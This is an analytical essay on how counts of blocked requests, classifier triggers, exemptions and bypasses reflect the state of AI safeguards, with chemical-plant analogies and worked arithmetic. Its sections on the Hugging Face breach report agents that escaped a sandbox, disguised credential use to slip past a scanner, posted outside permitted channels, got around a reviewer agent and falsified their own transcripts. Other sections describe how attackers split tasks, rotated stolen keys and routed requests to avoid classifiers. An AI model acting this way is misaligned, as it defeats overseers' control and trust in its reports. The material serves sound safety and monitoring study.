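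OpenAI does grade the effect of influence operations, using the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. In June it placed the second Chinese group, the one that asked about monitoring people's opinions, in Category One, the lowest, because the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. The Russian operation reached Category Five, the second highest. These grades are much more informative than a count of operations, but they measure only what happened, whereas CCPS advises plants to consider what could have happened as well. The evidence can also be unreliable, since the Russian operators claimed credit for events they had not caused.

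Anthropic's cases vary just as much in scale. Its September 2026 threat report describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China, who used groups of AI agents against roughly 50 organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also reports that one subscriber used Claude to do the engineering for an entire surveillance platform. If Anthropic banned that subscriber before July, the case would count as one of the 11.4 million bans, the same as an account that only broke the rule on supported regions.

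Google's reports raise a similar question about trends. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly using AI to speed up their work in the last quarter of 2025, and the group's May 2026 report describes a move towards use on an industrial scale. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page introduces a newer edition that covers Gemini and other companies' tools. The investigators may well be right about the direction, since they see evidence that outsiders do not. If Google regularly published the number of harmful requests to Gemini alongside the total number of requests, others could check the part of the claim that concerns Google's own models.

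### What the law requires developers to count

Three recent sets of rules for advanced AI require incident reports, but none requires developers to publish how many requests or actions their safeguards blocked.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and commits developers to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its outcome, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A classifier that blocks a request for nerve agent instructions prevents such an outcome, so the block is not a serious incident.

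California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the law's categories involve actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That category could include a case in which an outer safeguard stopped the model before it caused harm, but it would cover only the most alarming demands, not routine blocks.

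New York's RAISE Act (2025), which legislators amended to follow California's law more closely, also requires reports of safety incidents. Neither law would require a company to report that its classifiers blocked twice as many dangerous requests this year as last if no incident followed.

An older European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring counts. It obliges online services to report how they moderate content, including how accurate their automated tools are. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) therefore comes with standard templates for its figures, and OpenAI publishes reports under the same law. But Anthropic's report covers only certain features of Claude.ai. Among other measures, it describes how Anthropic has its search provider block web addresses that lead to illegal material. The Act was written for services that host content or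 help people find it, and a count of blocked web addresses doesn't measure how often a model started to write a dangerous answer.

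## Does rising demand on an outer AI safeguard show that an inner one is weakening?

Suppose a developer counts the real demands on its output classifier each month, excluding false alarms, and the count rises from 2,000 one month to 3,000 the next. A similar jump in relief valve lifts at a chemical plant would suggest a problem with the pressure control. The rise in classifier demands could mean that an inner safeguard is weakening, but it could also mean that more people asked for something harmful.

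### Attempts times misses

The output classifier faces a demand when a harmful request reaches the model and the model fails to refuse it, so

demands on the output classifier = harmful attempts × share the model fails to refuse.

If there are 100,000 attempts in a month and the model refuses 98% of them, 2,000 reach the classifier. If 3,000 reach it the next month, there could have been 150,000 attempts at the same refusal rate, 100,000 at a refusal rate of 97%, or a mixture of the two changes, such as 125,000 attempts at a refusal rate of 97.6%.

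A one-point drop in the model's refusal rate, from 98% to 97%, increases demands on the classifier by 50%, because the share of harmful requests that get past the model rises from 2% to 3%. If the classifier misses one harmful answer in 20, the number that reach users rises from 100 to 150 per 100,000 harmful requests. For a model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, a drop to 99.8% doubles the demands.

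A steady count of demands on the classifier doesn't prove that the model is refusing as reliably as before. If attempts fall by a third, from 100,000 to about 67,000, while the model's refusal rate slips from 98% to 97%, the classifier still faces about 2,000 demands.

Counting refusals as well would help. If they rise from 98,000 to 147,000, the extra demands probably come from extra attempts. But refusals would also rise if the model started refusing harmless questions more often, so somebody has to check what the refused requests were.

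### A fixed set of test requests

A developer can hold the attempts constant by sending the model the same 10,000 harmful requests every month. If the model refuses 98% of them, about 200 get past it. If the model weakens and refuses only 97%, about 300 do. The number stays near 200 if the public has merely sent more harmful requests.

With 10,000 tests, chance typically moves the count by about 14 in either direction, so a rise from 200 to 300 would be clear. With only 1,000 tests, the same change would be a rise from 20 to 30, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

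The test set can also identify a case that the live figures can't. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 attempts are crude and the model misses 1% of them, while the other 10,000 are skilful and it misses 11%. That produces 900 + 1,100 = 2,000 demands. If 10,000 of the crude attempts become skilful and the miss rates stay the same, demands rise to 800 + 2,200 = 3,000.

| What changed | Live attempts | Refused | Reached the classifier | Slipped past in 10,000 tests |
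|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| More attempts | 150,000 | 147,000 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Weaker model | 100,000 | 97,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| More skilful attempts | 100,000 | 97,000 | 3,000 | 200 |

In the last row, the model refuses a smaller share of real requests even though it hasn't changed. The developer may still need a better model, but searching the latest round of training for a mistake would be a waste of time.

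If a developer trains the model on the test requests or very similar ones, though, the model can keep passing the tests while getting worse at refusing new wordings. The developer should therefore keep some tests out of training. When it adds new tests, it should report results on the old and new tests separately.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use that the company's existing tests had not caught, and concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It also reports that when OpenAI built new tests from those failures and improved the model's results on them, the model behaved more safely in real use.

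### Changes in the classifier and its users

A new classifier can block more of the same traffic than the old one, as with the versions that Cunningham and colleagues compared. Removing false alarms from the count doesn't fully correct for this, because a version that catches 90% of harmful answers instead of 60% makes 50% more correct blocks.

Real changes can be much larger. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, reports that its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. A change that large would make a 50% rise in demands hard to see. The remedy is much the same as for the model. The developer can keep a fixed set of harmful and harmless answers and run each new version of the classifier on it.

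The classifier may also block more requests when new users join, such as a security company whose staff often ask about malware without intending harm. Counting blocks separately for new and old accounts would show whether the rise came from the new customers.

### Why an input classifier's count is different

An input classifier acts before the model receives the request. If a developer replaced its model with one that refused nothing, the classifier would block as many requests as before, at least until users noticed. The number it blocks depends on how many harmful requests arrive and how many of them it recognises, so that number gives no information about the model behind it.

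The number of input blocks is a useful rough measure of how many harmful requests people send. If input and output blocks both rise by 50%, the most likely explanation is that people are sending more of these requests. If only output blocks rise, the developer should check both the model and the input classifier.

Suppose a million harmful requests arrive and the input classifier catches 90% of them, so 100,000 reach the model. If the catch rate slips to 85%, 150,000 reach the model, and demands on the output classifier rise from 2,000 to 3,000. Input blocks fall by less than 6%, which would be easy to overlook. The defence that has weakened in this case is the input classifier, not the model's training.

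### When the agent creates the demand

Agents often trigger safeguards when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For example, an agent given an ordinary task may try on its own to delete a database or connect to a forbidden site. The number of blocked actions in these cases depends on how often the agent meets an obstacle or an opportunity to break the rules, and how often it then breaks them. A rising rate of blocked actions is more direct evidence about the model than it would be for a chatbot, because no malicious user could explain the rise.

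But the number of opportunities to go wrong can also change. Longer tasks, for example, lead to more blocked actions per task even if the proportion of actions blocked stays the same.

Impossible tasks have an even stronger effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a known software flaw to exploit. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission, so an unsolved task came up nearly 50 times as often as a solved one. A company that gave its agents more impossible tasks could therefore see many more blocked actions from the same model.

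The software and instructions around a model also affect its behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in later experiments on ExploitGym, the tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. If a developer edits those instructions, it has to repeat the fixed tests even though the model is the same.

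### What system cards show about successive models

OpenAI's recent system cards suggest that the model's own contribution can rise or fall between versions. GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although OpenAI says the absolute rates were low.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did better. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, the 5.6 model involved in the incident, attacked something other than the authorised target in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports fewer unauthorised transactions and fewer attempts to get around controls in realistic office and browsing tasks.

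Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's summary of the card, adds results from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol. It also never tried to get around Auto-review, the reviewer agent in Codex, while Sol did so at a rate of 5%.

Based on these figures, a company that moved its agents from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and then to Astra should expect blocked actions per task to rise and then fall, even if it gave them the same work throughout. Both changes would reflect real differences in the inner layer.

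The true failure rate could be higher than the measured 0%. Zero failures in 300 trials, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of 1%. OpenAI was also training its next models against the behaviour seen in the incident, so Astra may do better on a test modelled on that incident than on an unfamiliar one. If the warnings in the simulation depend on reading a model's written reasoning, fewer warnings could partly mean that the reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI is investigating a trend of that kind in Astra's results.

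### Agents that keep trying

The model described in OpenAI's July post could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted its results on a public site, although its instructions were to post only to an internal channel. In another, after a scanner blocked its attempt to use a login credential, the model disguised its next attempt so the scanner would not recognise it.

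A model that keeps trying after being blocked raises the count of blocks and has more chances to succeed, as did the agent that tried 20 ways to delete a database. A developer could track this persistence directly by measuring the share of blocks after which the agent tries again for the same outcome. In the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, that share was zero out of seven.

OpenAI responded to these failures by pausing internal access to the model, improving its training and adding a monitor that follows the whole session, since a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

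This replay is a fixed test set for agents, but its results are noisy because the model doesn't do the same thing every time. If each of ten situations produces a bad action 60% of the time, one replay of all ten could easily produce anywhere from four to eight bad actions. A developer would need to replay each situation many times to tell whether the model had improved.

### What OpenAI's records showed before the breach

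The Hugging Face breach allows a rough check of whether logs give warning. The test was meant to measure the agents' full abilities, so they ran without the classifiers that protect OpenAI's public products, and there were no classifier triggers to count. The outer layers were mainly a sandbox and limits on network access. The agents could install software from an internal package store, which they used to pass messages to one another and to reach the internet.

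OpenAI's technical report makes it possible to compare what its systems or staff picked up with what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems picked up | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not understand the significance of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and let the test continue |
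| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store | Staff found a serious break-in, rebuilt the store and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 6 July | The rebuilt store refused three attempts to reach outside sites | None described |
| 9 July | Network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet | None described |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

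The intrusion into Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had a sighting more than six weeks beforehand and an alert two weeks beforehand, but the alert that led it to stop the tests came six days after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company largely agrees, and accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

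The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse, because the responders had correctly worked out that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The decision is still hard to judge fairly without knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing, just as the warnings at Buncefield are hard to judge without records from other fuel depots. But this warning didn't depend on a count, because even the first agent to escape its restrictions needs investigating.

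### Would a count of blocked attempts have helped?

These warnings were mostly about things the agents had already managed to do. OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe a running count of refused connections, and such a count might have been misleading. An agent that finds a way through stops being refused, so the count can fall as the danger rises.

The package store's own records would have been more revealing. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They looked at a section of the store where about 20 million entries had built up in the two weeks after the rebuild. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had left for each other. From a sample of the rest, METR estimates that over 90% came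 from attempts to cheat on cyber tasks and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. Anyone who had compared the number of new entries with a normal day's total would probably have noticed the difference.

They would have had to look often, because a monthly total would have arrived long after the attack was over. On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's data and others copied it. About 700 agents joined in. Counting them as 700 independent demands would be a mistake, since most were responding to the same messages.

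Such a count should also come from the safeguard's records, not only from the agent's. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. All the cases it found were small experiments, but an agent that could do this on a larger scale could hide its blocked attempts from anyone who relied on the transcript.

OpenAI found the clearest sign that the inner layer was weakening only afterwards, when it reviewed the written reasoning and actions of the model mainly responsible. During one of its training runs, the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden routes more and more often, and in some cases training had rewarded it for doing so. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply, which would not have been visible in a count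 that ignored severity.

So OpenAI's records contained evidence of a worsening model before the breach, but nobody had counted it. The analysts who later counted it knew what to look for, and they had adjusted their search to find the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. A reviewer in June would have had to pick out this trend from many others that led nowhere.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR did not check this because its investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident. Monitors developed with knowledge of one incident may also give less warning of a different one.

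OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, responders would have been expected to pause the test, because they had already found that the activity was real.

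## What do the counts mean when attackers adapt?

People who misuse an AI system can learn a good deal about its safeguards by seeing which requests fail, and they can then change the wording, the account or the model. Gas in a reactor does not adapt in this way to the pressure at which a relief valve is set to open.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request that a classifier blocked in May 2026, for help with a grant application about changes that could help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity. The request came through a platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer later tested the routing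 with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and counted the test as failed if they reached Claude.

If such routing works, Anthropic's classifiers block fewer requests while the scientists keep asking for the same help. At a chemical plant, fewer relief valve lifts under the same operating conditions usually mean better pressure control, but an AI developer needs more evidence before treating a falling count as a sign of improvement.

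### Deterrence, displacement and evasion

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 harmful requests in one month and blocks 900. The next month it blocks 450, although the developer hasn't changed it. Some attackers may have given up (deterrence), moved to another provider (displacement) or found wordings that the classifier misses (evasion).

| | Harmful requests here | Blocked | Missed | Moved to another provider |
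|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Deterrence | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| Displacement | 500 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Evasion | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 0 |

The number of blocks is the same in all three cases, but with evasion, 5.5 times as many harmful requests get through as in the first month.

Evidence of evasion often has to come from outside the block log. Of the nine influence operations in its September report, Anthropic found two after tips from outsiders. OpenAI tipped it off to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, and a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries tipped it off to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI learned of a scam operation in Cambodia from WhatsApp, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. If blocks fall while outsiders still find as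 much misuse, evasion is a better explanation than deterrence. Developers could check this by recording how they learned of each case, though the number of tips also depends on how hard outsiders look.

Displacement is hard to see without information from other providers. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to help train Zhipu's own models. Fable's safeguards got in the way, so Zhipu's staff switched to two models whose safeguards they judged weaker, the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. A count for Fable alone would have made it look as if the safeguards had deterred Zhipu.

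Moving people to a weaker model can still reduce the danger. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers restricted this work to its weakest models, and the company estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but its estimate is plausible for models that cannot do expert-level biology.

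A count near zero is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or on its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public. The safeguards may have worked, and Zhipu's switch shows that they drove at least one group elsewhere. But the result would be the same if Anthropic had failed to notice someone misusing Fable.

### More attackers, more persistence or better detection

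A large rise in the count may come from more people attacking or from a single organisation. In one of Anthropic's cases, an AI lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed. If each failure counted as a block, this experiment could add about 10,000 to a monthly total.

Counting accounts does not always show when one attacker is behind several of them. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic attributes more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Another attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist, rotated through stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Any blocks would have appeared under innocent customers' accounts.

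Better detection can also raise a count. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a change in what people asked for, with more searching for user accounts inside networks and less building of attack tools, which suggests more live attacks. But the sample would have shifted the same way if Anthropic had become better at recognising live attacks. Running the old detection methods on traffic from the second half would show how much of the rise remained.

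Each pair of explanations calls for a different check:

| Change in the count | Competing explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Deterrence or displacement | Whether similar activity has risen at other providers |
| Fall | Deterrence or evasion | Whether outsiders still find harm linked to the service |
| Fall | Displacement or evasion | Whether previously blocked accounts have gone quiet or remain active without blocks |
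| Rise | More attackers or one persistent attacker | Repeat attempts by the same account or linked accounts |
| Rise | More attackers or better detection | Results of the old and new safeguards on the same fixed tests |
| Rise | One persistent attacker or better detection | Repeat attempts and fixed tests together |

None of these checks is conclusive. A blocked account may become inactive because its owner has opened a new one, and an account that stays active may belong to an honest customer who triggered a false alarm.

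Fixed tests are better at explaining a rise in the count than at ruling out evasion, because attackers may have switched to wordings the tests don't include. Recent research generally finds that classifiers that stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks stop far fewer once attackers adapt to them. Developers also need testers who keep looking for new ways past the classifiers.

### What computer security has learned from blocked attacks

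Computer security teams have counted suspicious activity for decades. An intrusion detection system watches computers or network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, because real intrusions are rare and false alarms can easily outnumber them. False alarms can also outnumber real attacks among blocked AI requests.

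Deterrence makes this problem worse because it removes real alarms and leaves the false ones. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false alarms as thoroughly as correct ones, which is another reason for AI developers to check samples of their blocks.

Even a total with no false alarms can be misleading. *Why I'm Not Sold on Machine Learning in Autonomous Security*, a blog post by the security company ForAllSecure, distinguishes attacks from intrusions, in which somebody gets in. An automated sweep for open connections on a computer does not compromise it, and novices who try default passwords will probably fail. A targeted attack is much more likely to succeed. If a company counts all three together, its total will mostly reflect automated sweeps and other crude attempts.

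Blocked AI requests vary in the same way. Thousands of people may paste an old jailbreak from a website while one person patiently develops a new one. A service that blocks a million copies of the old jailbreak isn't necessarily safer than one that blocks a thousand, because it may have more users who read that website.

Decoy computers, known as honeypots, give security teams a more independent measure of attempted attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so almost every connection to it is a scan, an attack or a mistake. If connections to the honeypots stay level while the defences on the real systems block half as many attacks as before, the attackers are probably still active and may have found a way past the defences.

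AI developers could do something similar with decoy API keys. According to Anthropic, attackers constantly search public code for keys that customers have exposed by accident. A developer could plant a key that belongs to no customer and record every attempt to use it, whether or not a classifier recognised the request as harmful. But the decoy would miss attackers who open their own accounts, and experienced attackers who look for exposed keys might learn to recognise it.

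### How GTG-1002 divided its work

A serious attack may also cause very few blocks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the group used Claude Code. The operators chose a target and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software then split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people approved the main steps,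 such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

All of these jobs were part of a real attack, so in principle they were demands on Anthropic's safeguards. But a classifier that judged each job separately would have had little reason to block it. Anthropic doesn't give the number of refusals or blocks.

The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, with several operations per second, faster than any human user could work. For an attack like this, the speed and length of a session may be a better warning than the number of blocked requests.

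Counting techniques would not have singled out the group either. Guru and colleagues scored each of their 832 accounts on the threat the person posed, how much the model helped, and the actual or possible damage. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 recognised attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous attackers are "not always the loudest". GTG-1002 stood out because its software linked the steps together with little human involvement.

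Less sophisticated attackers divide their work too. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but was less consistent when the developer split the work into small pieces across later sessions. Suppose ten direct requests lead to nine refusals, while the same project split into 30 requests leads to three. The number of refusals falls by two-thirds, even though the developer now gets most of the help they wanted.

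Some attackers don't need to split up their requests, because none of them looks suspicious. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The harm came from the deception and the payments, which were not visible in any single exchange.

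### Clusters of failed attempts

Many attackers are less careful than GTG-1002 and fail repeatedly before they find a method that works. The lab that wanted Claude's reasoning sent its 12,000 test requests first, then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets also had many requests blocked, according to Anthropic. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has an 82% chance of failing at least 20 times before succeeding.

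These failures are much easier to see in counts for each account than in a total. If a service has a million users who each make 200 harmless requests a month, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of those requests, it will have about 100,000 false alarms a month. An attacker with 50 blocked requests raises that total by only 0.05%, which nobody would notice. But an average user has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 13 million, so an account with 50 blocks stands out.

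In practice, errors are not independent, because people whose work resembles misuse are wrongly blocked more often. Suppose 1,000 of the users are virologists or security researchers, and the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of their requests. If they average ten blocks a month each, about 970 of them will have at least five. A reviewer who checked every account with five or more blocks would find hundreds of honest specialists for each attacker.

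If the limit were raised to 30, almost none of the specialists in this example would reach it, but an attacker would get more attempts. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding within five tries and a 26% chance within 30. The 2008 paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma: acting on every alarm wastes effort because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. A sensible compromise for an AI developer would be to have someone review an account after a few blocks and ban it only if the requests themselves look harmful.

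Clusters are a better warning than totals, but mainly for attackers who fail often and in one place. An attacker who practises on an unmonitored model may arrive with a method that already works, and one with many accounts can spread the failures out. If a lab divided 12,000 test requests evenly among 3,500 accounts, each account would make three or four, below a limit of five.

To catch such an attacker, a developer has to link the accounts before it counts their blocks. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and no longer relies on individual bans. A ban can also reveal links between accounts. When Anthropic shut down one large pool of accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If a group of accounts becomes busy just after a ban and sends the same kind of requests, its blocks probably belong in the same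 cluster as those of the banned accounts.

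## Should switched-off safeguards and exemptions be counted too?

A count of blocked requests also falls when somebody switches the safeguard off. Technicians at process plants routinely bypass an interlock so they can test or repair its pressure sensor without shutting down the whole unit. Until someone restores the interlock, it will not act even if the pressure gets dangerously high.

Suppose a high-pressure trip has a PFD of 0.01 and faces one demand a year. Technicians bypass it for 438 hours a year, or 5% of the time, and during those hours its PFD is 1. The average over the year is

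0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595,

so the accident frequency is about six times as high as without the bypass. Meanwhile the trip activates slightly less often, about 0.94 times a year instead of 0.99.

The real effect may be worse, because plants often bypass interlocks during start-ups and repairs, when upsets are more likely. If a fifth of all demands occur in those 438 hours, the average PFD is about 0.21 and accidents are 21 times as frequent. The trip also activates 20% less often, which could be mistaken for better pressure control.

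### How plants control a bypass

Plants usually require a bypass to have approval from someone with authority, a set end time, and a compensating measure, such as an operator who watches a second gauge and can stop the feed by hand. If that operator would catch nine in ten pressure rises, the average PFD in the first example drops from 0.0595 to 0.0145.

CCPS lists upsets during a bypass as near misses, along with two events that need no upset: defeating a critical device without following the plant's procedure, and leaving a bypass on after the crew has gone. It also suggests tracking the share of production time that a safety-critical item spends in a failed state. That indicator covers failures found by inspection or through a breakdown, so a plant would have to add the time that items are deliberately bypassed.

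Plants can track both the number of bypasses and their total hours. Fifty one-hour bypasses and one fifty-hour bypass give the same exposure, but the short ones create fifty chances to forget to restore the interlock, while the long one suggests a repair is late. Neither figure includes a bypass that nobody knows about, such as the disabled switch at Buncefield.

### Vetted users with fewer safeguards

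AI developers mostly grant exemptions to particular users rather than for a set number of hours. In 2025, Anthropic let some users work without the classifiers that restrict its models' output, after manually checking their organisations and information security.

Anthropic now releases the same model under two names. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also the same model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

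Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of cybersecurity exemptions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers in its Daybreak programme.

| Tier | What it opens up | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
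| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | General models without the outer cyber safeguards | Approved organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | A cyber model trained to refuse less | Approved organisations and individuals |

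Daybreak's Blue tier removes an outer layer of safeguards but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The Red tier also changes those refusals. In OpenAI's tests on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while the cyber model under Red completed 95.0%. Removing the outer layer makes little difference on these requests because the model still refuses almost all of them. A register that recorded only "exempt" would not distinguish an account that gets 20 of 1,000 such requests answered from one that gets 950.

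OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse or their own behaviour. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use other measures to compensate. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and, since September, has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. Anthropic requires background checks and limits on outgoing network connections for its two higher tiers. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the exemption until it is back within the limit.

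These measures matter because a stolen exempt account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Someone like the hacktivist who rotated through stolen API keys could use it to ask for an exploit without triggering the usual block.

### What exemptions are good for

Many people who defend computer systems have faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

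Giving them access seems to have substantial benefits. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that partners with access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, had found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws by Anthropic's count. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings from 65 open-source projects, which led to 661 patches. The projects' maintainers accepted 458 of those patches, which are the best evidence here because people outside OpenAI judged them. But we can't tell from any of these figures how many flaws the same models would have found with ordinary safeguards on.

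Exemptions can also make the block log more useful. If the developer in the earlier example exempted its virologists and security researchers, reviewers who checked every account with five or more blocks would mostly find attackers.

The alternative is to make the classifier more precise for everybody, and Anthropic has done some of this too. Its cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Part of that fall comes from a change in the rules, because Anthropic now lets all users look for software vulnerabilities. Like raising a trip setting, the rule change lowers the count even if people ask for the same things.

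### When 2% of traffic holds 40% of the risk

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a month, including 1,000 that its classifier should block if an ordinary user sent them. Approved security teams send 2% of all requests but 400 of those 1,000, which is unsurprising given their work.

| | All requests | High-risk requests | High-risk requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | 9,800,000 | 600 | 61 |
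| Exempt accounts | 200,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Even a perfect classifier would log only 600 of the 1,000. If the developer introduced the exemption this month, the log would fall by 40% even though people's requests had not changed.

The danger from the missing 400 requests depends on how well the developer vets its users. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of the 600 requests from ordinary accounts, and all 30 it misses are harmful. If 1% of the exempt requests come from a stolen account or a dishonest tester, the exemption adds four harmful requests to those 30. If 20% do, it adds 80. Assuming each harmful request does similar harm, the exemption is as dangerous as the classifier's misses when 7.5% of exempt requests are harmful (30 ÷ 400). A block log cannot show whether the actual share is above or below 7.5%.

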